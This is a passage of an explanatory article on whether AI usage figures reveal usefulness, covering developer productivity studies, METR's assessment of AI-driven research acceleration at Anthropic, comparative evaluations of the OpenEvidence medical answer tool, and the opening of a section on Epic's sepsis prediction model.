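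Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and told them to move to Copilot CLI. The researchers stopped their analysis before that date because the logs would have shown Claude Code use collapsing and Copilot CLI use surging for reasons unrelated to engineers' preferences. An outsider with only the usage figures could easily have mistaken these changes for evidence of the products' quality.

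Most research on developer productivity doesn't use logs. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that studies most often measure productivity by surveying developers about their satisfaction. In such surveys, developers who accept more AI suggestions generally report feeling more productive. Results for measured output are less consistently favourable. Randomized field experiments have found anything from no significant change in merged pull requests to a clear increase. At one company, 39 developers showed no change in commits over two years, while studies that track AI use directly have found increases in merged pull requests of between a few percent and over 60%. Developers also had positive impressions of early code-completion tools, but the effects on output were small or undetectable.

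### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He defined productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

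Before they adopted AI, the early adopters were already producing far more pull requests than their colleagues. The gap was nearly two standard deviations, which would put a typical early adopter level with roughly the top few percent of the other developers. Comparing the output of adopters and non-adopters directly would therefore have been misleading, so the researchers instead used difference-in-differences, which compares each developer with her own past and then subtracts the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

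Suppose a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 13 after she starts using an agent. Over the same months, colleagues whose habits have not changed go from 5 to 5.5. Her output rose by 30% and theirs by 10%, so the estimated effect is 1.3/1.1, or about 18%. It makes no difference that she produced twice as much as they did to begin with. The basic version of the researchers' model is

log(y) = α + β₁ × Adopted + β₂ × Post + error

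y is the number of pull requests a developer wrote in a month, α is that developer's baseline, Adopted is 1 in months when she used an AI tool and 0 otherwise, and Post marks the period after the mandate. Because the model uses logarithms, a β₁ of 0.11 means about 12% more pull requests.

That is roughly what the researchers found when a developer started using AI, and her output kept rising as she used it more. With strict controls for anything that raised the whole company's output in a given month, her output reached 1.5 times its earlier level at the amount of use the researchers observed, and doubled only after about nine months of use. The mandate had little immediate effect. Output per engineer across the company approached twice its old level in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

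The additional pull requests were larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, which suggests that developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet such a target. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. This is good evidence that developers produced more code that their colleagues accepted.

However, acceptance had become a weaker sign of quality. The number of merged pull requests was a check on quality only because reviewers could reject changes. Each reviewer now handled about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the mandate, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

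The company reversed about the same share of changes as before, and fixes after merging also stayed flat. This is somewhat reassuring, but a change is reversed only when somebody notices a fault, and with less careful review, people may have noticed a smaller share of faults. It is also possible that quality did not fall at all, since automated reviewers may catch faults that tired humans miss.

Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between people but not changes that coincide with adoption. If a developer starts using an agent when she joins a new project, some of her gain may come from the project. He et al. consider the evidence strong that AI use raised output, but say they cannot determine exactly how much. They also regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment.

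The gain was mostly in newer projects and barely present in old ones, at a company whose core program dates from 2012. METR's first trial, in which experienced developers were slower with AI, also used large, old projects, so the two results conflict less than they seem to from the headline numbers.

### When use becomes a target

The company set a target for output, but other employers expect their staff to use AI. He and colleagues report that Shopify expects all its staff to use AI well and that Coinbase fired engineers for not adopting AI tools.

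Such policies weaken adoption figures as evidence of quality. If an engineer could lose her job for refusing to use the tool, she will probably use it whether it helps or not, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. When a firm reports 100% adoption after threatening dismissals, the figure largely reflects the threat. The mandate may still be wise, because the developers in He's study gained more the longer they used AI, and some people would never get past the first frustrating weeks without a push. But the firm needs another measure to find out whether the mandate worked.

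A ranking can distort use even without a threat. Meta had a dashboard that ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge for them. *Fortune*, as quoted by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, reported that employees on the dashboard used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, about half a percent of the total. At $5 per million tokens, the lowest rate for Claude Opus 4.6, that person's use could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

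These numbers do not prove that anyone used tokens just to climb the ranking, and the top user may have been running something valuable. But the ranking could not separate valuable use from use meant only to raise a rank. An agent that solves a problem on the first attempt uses fewer tokens than one that fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth, so a better tool can lower its user's rank. An employee can also easily raise her rank by leaving agents running on work that nobody needs. Merged pull requests are harder to inflate because another person has to approve each one, although the company with the doubling target shows that pressure to raise the count can fall on the people who approve them.

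### From written code to released software

A pull request is still several steps away from software in use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied later steps, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It combined their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool between 2022 and 2026.

The tools belong to three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Synchronous agents write and edit code while the developer works alongside them. Asynchronous agents work on a task independently and return finished changes. The table gives the estimated combined effect of adopting all three.

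| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI's measured effect was an increase of more than 1,600% in lines of code but only 30% in releases. The steepest drop is between lines of code and commits, because the average commit became about six times as long. Some of the additional lines may be useful, but a line of code was clearly worth less than before.

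To account for keen adopters, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been about equally active over the previous 12 weeks. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users today use AI tools privately. They also required the matched developer to be similarly active on the day corresponding to the adoption date. Otherwise, adopters would look more productive simply because they were working that day.

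A developer might still adopt an agent because she is about to start a large project. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools that do not use AI. If output rose similarly after developers started using those tools, the jump after adopting an agent would be weak evidence of an effect from AI. They also found that adopters and their matches had been on similar paths before adoption, and that the effects grew around the dates of major model releases. These checks make a large selection effect less likely but don't rule it out, and the largest multiples in the table deserve the most caution.

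The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a "weak link" model, in which AI speeds up some stages of production and people limit the others. How badly the human stages limit the total depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A simple version with two equally important inputs, AI-written code A and human effort H, is

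output = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The researchers estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If A and H both start at 1, output is also 1. If AI then doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies the code by ten, output rises by about 26%, and adding more code cannot raise it further. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the full model repeats the calculation at each stage from code to release. But the example shows how a very large, real gain at one stage can make little difference to the final output.

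Even a release has no value until somebody uses it, so the researchers looked at new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, mildly in Google's and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience.

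Many of the additional apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer than three months to be discovered, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of what coding agents produce and might well be more useful than another app in a crowded store. MIT Sloan's article about the study, *AI boosts worker productivity*, adds the researchers' view that better AI will be able to relieve some of the human bottlenecks. The 30% figure comes from data that end in early 2026, so it is not necessarily a ceiling.

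### What the AI laboratories count

The companies that make coding agents are also among their heaviest users. A real speed-up would matter most in their own research, because each improvement in AI could then help them build the next one faster. Here again, much of the public evidence on whether agents speed up research consists of usage and code counts.

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines per day as in its early years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Anthropic also says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to inflate the count.

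Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as code written before 2025, he found that coding agents alone would have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers under several standard economic models. Others at METR disagree with him. His result depends heavily on the assumption about lines, which fits badly with Demirer's finding that lines grew far faster than commits, although those developers mostly worked under looser conditions than a laboratory's code review.

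Anthropic has also reported that its Mythos model made staff about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers one straightforward reading of that claim: Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

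In February 2026, Anthropic cited a survey of its employees as part of its case that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In an outside review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey was little evidence either way, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

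OpenAI has published figures on both use and success. In September 2026, its research organisation ran agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered or how much faster research went. A slow agent adds more hours than a fast one for the same task. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), also warns that overall progress will probably lag behind such metrics because research has many other bottlenecks.

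OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Some spent up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In October, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users.

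The completion rates are a much better measure of competence than the spending, because failed attempts cost money too. The 25% rate also shows that people can use an agent heavily even when it often fails. That may be sensible if a researcher can spot a failure quickly and an occasional success saves her an afternoon.

But these rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. If agents did only monitoring and inference-code tasks, in equal numbers, their overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers learned to give them four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. However, OpenAI says its researchers have been giving agents more complex tasks over time, in which case the doubling since March would understate how much the agents improved.

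Google DeepMind is the clearest case of heavy use without a measured speed-up. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article in Decrypt, the company reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not significantly accelerated, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

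In an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a more positive account than the October report. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. He may have been using the term broadly or thinking of newer results. The October report should still count for more until Google DeepMind publishes figures that show the change, because the report rests on a measured trend and the interview does not.

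### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of whether AI is speeding up a laboratory. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, an effort equal to about two and a half people working full time. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing power, headcount and AI usage. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

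Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table lists this judgment alongside the published measurements, as reported in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Evidence | Rate relative to before |
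|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment of model progress | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed with AI | About 12 times |

The benchmark index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR fitted one trend to the scores up to October 2025 and another to later scores, and compared their slopes. A ratio of 1.9 means a year of recent progress equaled nearly two years at the old pace. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about task difficulty, which is why other analyses give a wider range.

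Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased internal models make a lasting change in that rate more plausible. However, Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

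The benchmark figures in the table measure what the models could do, not uptake, so the index would be the same if Anthropic's staff had never used them. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. METR treated that figure as very loose evidence. The interviews helped explain how AI might be speeding up progress. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas.

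The gap between 12 and 2 could exist without anyone exaggerating, though some people probably did. Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day experiment on her own work and the other five waiting for a model to train. If AI makes her 12 times as fast, her work takes less than half a day, but the training still takes five days, so the experiment finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. She may also run more experiments that lead nowhere.

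METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in progress by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the explanation. Hiring was a more likely explanation, and one employee said it was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. METR's guess is much less certain than the finding that progress sped up, because a benchmark trend measures how fast models improve but not why.

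AI also wrote most of the code at Google DeepMind, but one company's capability index rose at a steady rate while the other's accelerated. The two indexes may not be comparable, and the companies may use AI in different ways. Still, no one could have told from the share of AI-written code alone which company's index had accelerated.

Readers cannot fully check METR's judgment because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR was not paid, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing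 power between safety and capabilities research. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the wider process, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

The missing evidence matters because the estimate is so close to the twofold mark that Anthropic had used in public. In its August risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. A private version was less certain, Brinsa reports, and METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

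## OpenEvidence: a medical answer tool that most US doctors use

Doctors can rarely check an AI tool's advice as quickly as engineers can run the code it writes, because some patients recover after poor advice and others get worse after good advice. OpenEvidence, a tool from an American company of the same name, answers doctors' medical questions, such as which drug to prescribe, within seconds and with citations. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. According to *OpenEvidence* (Paragi, 2026), the collection holds about 35 million publications, including the full text of *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

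OpenEvidence is free for doctors. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that advertising by drug and device companies funds the core product, and that users need the federal identification number issued to licensed providers. Doctors sign up directly rather than through their hospitals, chief executive Daniel Nadler told MedCity News (2026). Uptake is therefore better evidence of reliability and capability here than at a company that fires people for not using AI, although a free sign-up proves little by itself.

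OpenEvidence was worth $1 billion in spring 2025 and $15 billion by October 2026. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, writes that the company appeals to investors mainly because of its success with doctors.

### Where the 40% and 65% figures come from

The claim that 40% of US physicians use OpenEvidence comes from the company's 2025 funding announcement. By April 2026 the company was describing the figure as daily use, but Paragi found no published method that defines daily use or explains the sampling.

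The share of doctors who use OpenEvidence can vary severalfold depending on how "use" is defined. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, Nadler told one of his investors that over 100,000 US physicians would probably use the tool that day. Moments later he gave about the same number for monthly use, then said that 300,000 to 400,000 monthly users "touch our system", of whom more than 200,000 log in and ask questions. He put the number of US doctors at about a million, so someone could cite the interview for a share of 10%, 20% or 40%.

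The 65% figure also comes from the company, which told NBC News in May 2026 that about 650,000 American physicians used the tool. Boing Boing's account gives no time period, but the figure seems most likely to refer to monthly use. A JAMA study from October, summarised in the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), counted just over 703,000 monthly active users. Those users were clinicians, a term that often includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If any of them were not doctors, the share of US physicians using the tool must be lower than 703,000 out of a million. In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) went further and claimed that a majority of US physicians use the tool on an average day.

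Independent surveys confirm heavy use but not these percentages. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. More than 80% used AI professionally, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care. The second figure includes tools from every maker, so it is hard to reconcile with 40% of physicians using OpenEvidence every day, unless many OpenEvidence users did not describe their use that way.

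Paragi cites two other surveys to support the 40%. In one, 51.9% of respondents at a single academic hospital used OpenEvidence. In the other, OpenEvidence accounted for 44.9% of the AI use that doctors reported. Because that is a share of use rather than of doctors, we can infer little from it about how many doctors use OpenEvidence daily.

Whatever the exact percentage of doctors who use OpenEvidence, its users tend to return. The JAMA study analysed 271 million questions from more than 950,000 clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, and found that 90% of active users returned from one month to the next. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company, so the study's numbers are not fully independent either.

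In the same study, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, depending on the specialty. An endocrinologist asking about a skin rash would have difficulty noticing a wrong answer. Many of these answers are therefore credence goods, meaning that users can't easily judge their quality even after using them. This makes returning users weaker evidence of accuracy. About 33% of questions were about treatment and only 14% about diagnosis, while most published tests of medical AI focus on diagnosis and exam questions.

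### The NYU comparison

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of an established medical reference work, with three general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. There were three tests:

- 500 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
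- 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores each answer against a rubric, or checklist, that physicians helped to write.
- 100 real queries that NYU clinicians had sent to the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system wrote them. Three physicians rated each answer.

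Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the general-purpose models did better on all three. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies, gives the average scores on the real queries. The researchers also included Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results.

| System | Average score on 100 real queries (1 to 4) |
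|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. But the scores were all fairly high, and the systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful or made-up content. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, scoring 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

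An earlier preprint of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), is still in circulation. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no physicians rated the answers. Its MedQA scores of 96.2% for GPT-5 and 89.6% for OpenEvidence therefore describe different models from those in the published study. It also repeated the claim that 40% of US physicians use OpenEvidence, but the researchers deleted that claim after a reviewer objected that company figures are not epidemiologic facts.

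### The company's objections

OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study and apologise publicly. One of its two main complaints was contamination: the general-purpose models may have seen the MedQA and HealthBench questions during training. The journal's reviewers had raised this too, and the researchers conceded that they could not rule it out. They answered this concern well with the set of 100 hospital queries, which had never been public and produced the same ranking. The company also uses MedQA in its own publicity, and in September it announced that its new Darwin model had scored 100% on the test, according to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. If contamination makes MedQA scores uninformative, that presumably applies to Darwin's score too.

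OpenEvidence's other complaint was that the NYU researchers had not disclosed a conflict of interest. The company said they had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that his team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and the hospital require. He declined to comment further, neither confirming nor denying the request. A grudge could affect which tests researchers choose, but it could hardly affect the physicians' scores, because the physicians did not know which system they were rating. The 2025 preprint did disclose that Oermann consulted for Google, whose model later came first in those ratings.

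Another of the reviewers' objections is probably more serious. The researchers queried the general-purpose models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to a system, but typed their questions into a web browser for the clinical tools, which they said had no public API. Browsers can add hidden instructions and cut answers short. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) later tested some clinical products both ways in *First, do NOHARM*, a study of potential harm from AI medical advice, and the hand-typed version scored lower every time. The two rounds took place on different dates, so the method may not fully explain the gap. Still, the NYU scores could understate what OpenEvidence can do.

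The NYU team also collected some of OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and others in February 2026, but collected all the general-purpose models' answers in February. Part of the study may therefore compare an older version of OpenEvidence with newer general-purpose models.

### A second study with the opposite result

Within weeks, another preprint put OpenEvidence first. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used Real-POCQi, a set of 620 questions drawn from those US physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June. Physicians from 36 states, 149 in all, graded answers to questions in their own specialty. They compared anonymous answers in pairs from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

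The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence had a win difference of 25 points on accuracy, 26 on how easy the answer was to verify, 30 on clinical usefulness, 31 on completeness and 39 on source quality. No other system had a positive win difference on all five.

A lead of 25 points means that the share of comparisons OpenEvidence won was 25 points higher than the share it lost, not that its answers were 25% more accurate. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time, less accurate 15% of the time, and about even the remaining 40%. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians considered "much better", the overall lead on accuracy fell to about 10 points.

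OpenEvidence helped design the study's data collection, supplied the questions and paid the physicians who completed the survey. None of the researchers works for the company, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which, following a plan fixed in advance. The company emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% finished it. Those who did may be unusually fond of the product or recognise its style. This doesn't seem to explain the result, because the roughly half without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 23 points compared with 34 among account holders.

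### How both results could be right

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the outcome.

| | NYU's real queries | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Where doctors had asked the questions | A hospital's private GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physician graders | 12 | 149, matched by specialty |
| Graders' task | Score each answer separately | Compare two answers |
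| Qualities graded | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking, completeness |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Web browser | API |

Doctors choose different tools for different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who co-wrote the NOHARM study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as drug doses but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. Suppose OpenEvidence gives the better answer to 60% of lookups and 40% of tricky cases. If 80% of the questions on OpenEvidence are lookups, it will win 56% of comparisons on those questions. If only 20% of the questions on the hospital's GPT are lookups, OpenEvidence will win 44% of comparisons on those questions. Each tool would then do better on its own users' questions, and both studies would be correct.

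But the source of the questions cannot be the only reason the two studies disagree. Feng and colleagues also included 187 HealthBench questions, and physicians still preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 14 points, but in the NYU study it lost on HealthBench. The two studies may have drawn different questions from that benchmark, but the grading method probably mattered too. NYU used a panel of AI models to check HealthBench answers against fixed rubrics. Many HealthBench prompts come from laypeople, and one NYU reviewer doubted whether it was fair to grade a tool for professionals on how well it communicates with laypeople.

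AI grading alone is not an obvious explanation. When Feng and colleagues had three AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models also generally ranked OpenEvidence first, though the rest of their rankings differed from the physicians'.

The two studies also had physicians grade different qualities, which favoured different systems. The NYU team asked about clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point, but not about sources. Feng's team left out clarity and asked about sources and ease of checking, which suit a tool built around citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of OpenEvidence in one study and behind it in the other, so newer competitors do not explain the reversal. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies.

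Real-POCQi is the better guide to the questions doctors ask OpenEvidence, because it is larger and used specialists, but the NYU study is more independent of the company. Neither shows which system is more accurate for medical questions in general.

### Which tool doctors chose, and which did less harm

In its July press release, OpenEvidence argues directly that uptake can be trusted. It says doctors are trained to weigh evidence, know "within a handful of queries" whether an AI is good enough, and do not return to tools that fail them. As support, it cites the NOHARM study, which reported separate findings on potential harm and on the tools doctors chose.

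Wu and colleagues measured harm using 100 cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had asked a specialist for written advice. They made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the answer. A panel of 29 physicians rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug. An AI system could err by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something important. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

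In one case, a cancer patient had a severe reaction to an infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving the oncologist and an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower drip.

The systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The four clinical tools had lower rates than the general-purpose models, and the differences among the four were not statistically significant. The paper's main text does not name them, but Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, says that his employer's product, Doximity Ask, scored better than OpenEvidence, so both were apparently among the four. That ranking means little because the differences were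 not significant. OpenEvidence is more popular than its direct competitors, but its risk of severe harm was not measurably lower.

Multiplying these percentages by the 27 million clinical encounters in which doctors used OpenEvidence in April would not show how many patients were harmed. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told.

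The finding about choice comes from a randomized experiment in the same study, in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any resource they liked. Plans were better on average when physicians could use AI, but this shows a benefit from GPT-5.4 and from the mix of tools physicians chose, not from OpenEvidence.

According to the press release, physicians who were free to choose their tools used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their plans and all other outside chatbots combined for 19.8%. That is 45 and 40 of 202 plans, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also appears to leave out the study's own GPT-5.4 window, which these physicians could use. The release says to take the study's benchmark results "with a grain of salt", but does not say the same of the figures on physicians' choices.

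Even a large gap would be evidence of quality only if doctors can tell good advice from bad, and the studies give some reasons to doubt that they can. More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. An answer that leaves out an important test can look as polished as a complete one, and the doctor who most needs the reminder is the least likely to notice that it is missing. Physicians in the experiment also left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had included them all, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the AI's. Some may have been keeping their answers short, but others probably did not recognise the value of the suggestions.

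Physicians also disagree about the quality of answers. Agreement among the NYU raters was between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though their ratings rarely differed by more than one point. Real-POCQi used a different statistic and found agreement of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities and 0.09 on ease of checking. If specialists who compare answers side by side agree this weakly, a busy doctor who sees one answer per query is unlikely to learn how good the answers are "within a handful of queries".

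### Hard questions and patient outcomes

OpenEvidence does much worse on difficult specialist questions than its licensing-exam scores suggest. Paragi describes a preprint that tested it on MedXpertQA, a set of ten-option questions from specialty board exams. OpenEvidence's best overall accuracy was 34%, where guessing would give 10%. DeepConsult, the company's slower research tool, reached 41%. Neither tool ever replied that it did not know, and about 2% of OpenEvidence's answers were not among the ten options. Paragi notes that the preprint does not state how many questions it used, so the 34% could be imprecise. The company has released three new models since then. A tool with this record could still satisfy most users, because most of their questions are easier than these.

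Doctors may also value the tool for confirming what they already think. In a study of trainee doctors at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts, OpenEvidence's answers scored 3.75 out of 4 for relevance and 3.30 for overall satisfaction, but only 1.95 for their effect on the clinical decision. Paragi concludes that the tool mostly confirmed the doctors' existing views. Quick confirmation with a citation is a good reason to use a tool every day, but many of those uses do not test whether it can correct a doctor who is wrong.

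OpenEvidence's popularity was a fair guide to whether doctors would find it useful, and was at least consistent with the low potential for harm that NOHARM found in clinical tools. But it did not reveal the omissions or the poor results on board-exam questions, and could not show whether general-purpose models answer better.

There is even less evidence about patients. The JAMA study measured neither accuracy nor health outcomes, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves outcomes. Rodman replied that nobody necessarily expects a reference work to do so. That is reasonable for a tool that only looks things up, but a third of the questions doctors ask OpenEvidence are about how to treat someone. A trial like the one researchers in Kenya ran on a different AI tool could test whether the answers help those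 patients.

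## Decision support built into medical records: the Epic sepsis model and a Kenyan trial

Doctors choose to use OpenEvidence. Many other medical AI tools are built into the electronic health record, the software in which clinicians write notes and order tests, and run automatically once a hospital switches them on. They provide decision support, meaning that they advise clinicians, who make the final decision. Their usage figures mostly reflect what managers chose, so a tool can process every patient's records in a hospital even if the doctors ignore it.

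### A warning system that came with the software

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites an estimate that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing, and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, so hospitals had good reason to want an early warning system.

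In 2018, Epic Systems released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using Epic's software. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model before anyone outside Epic had tested it adequately. Because the model was part of software the hospitals already had, a poor model could have spread almost as easily as a good one.

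### The Michigan audit

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was within the range that Epic recommended. Their totals give this table of hospital stays:

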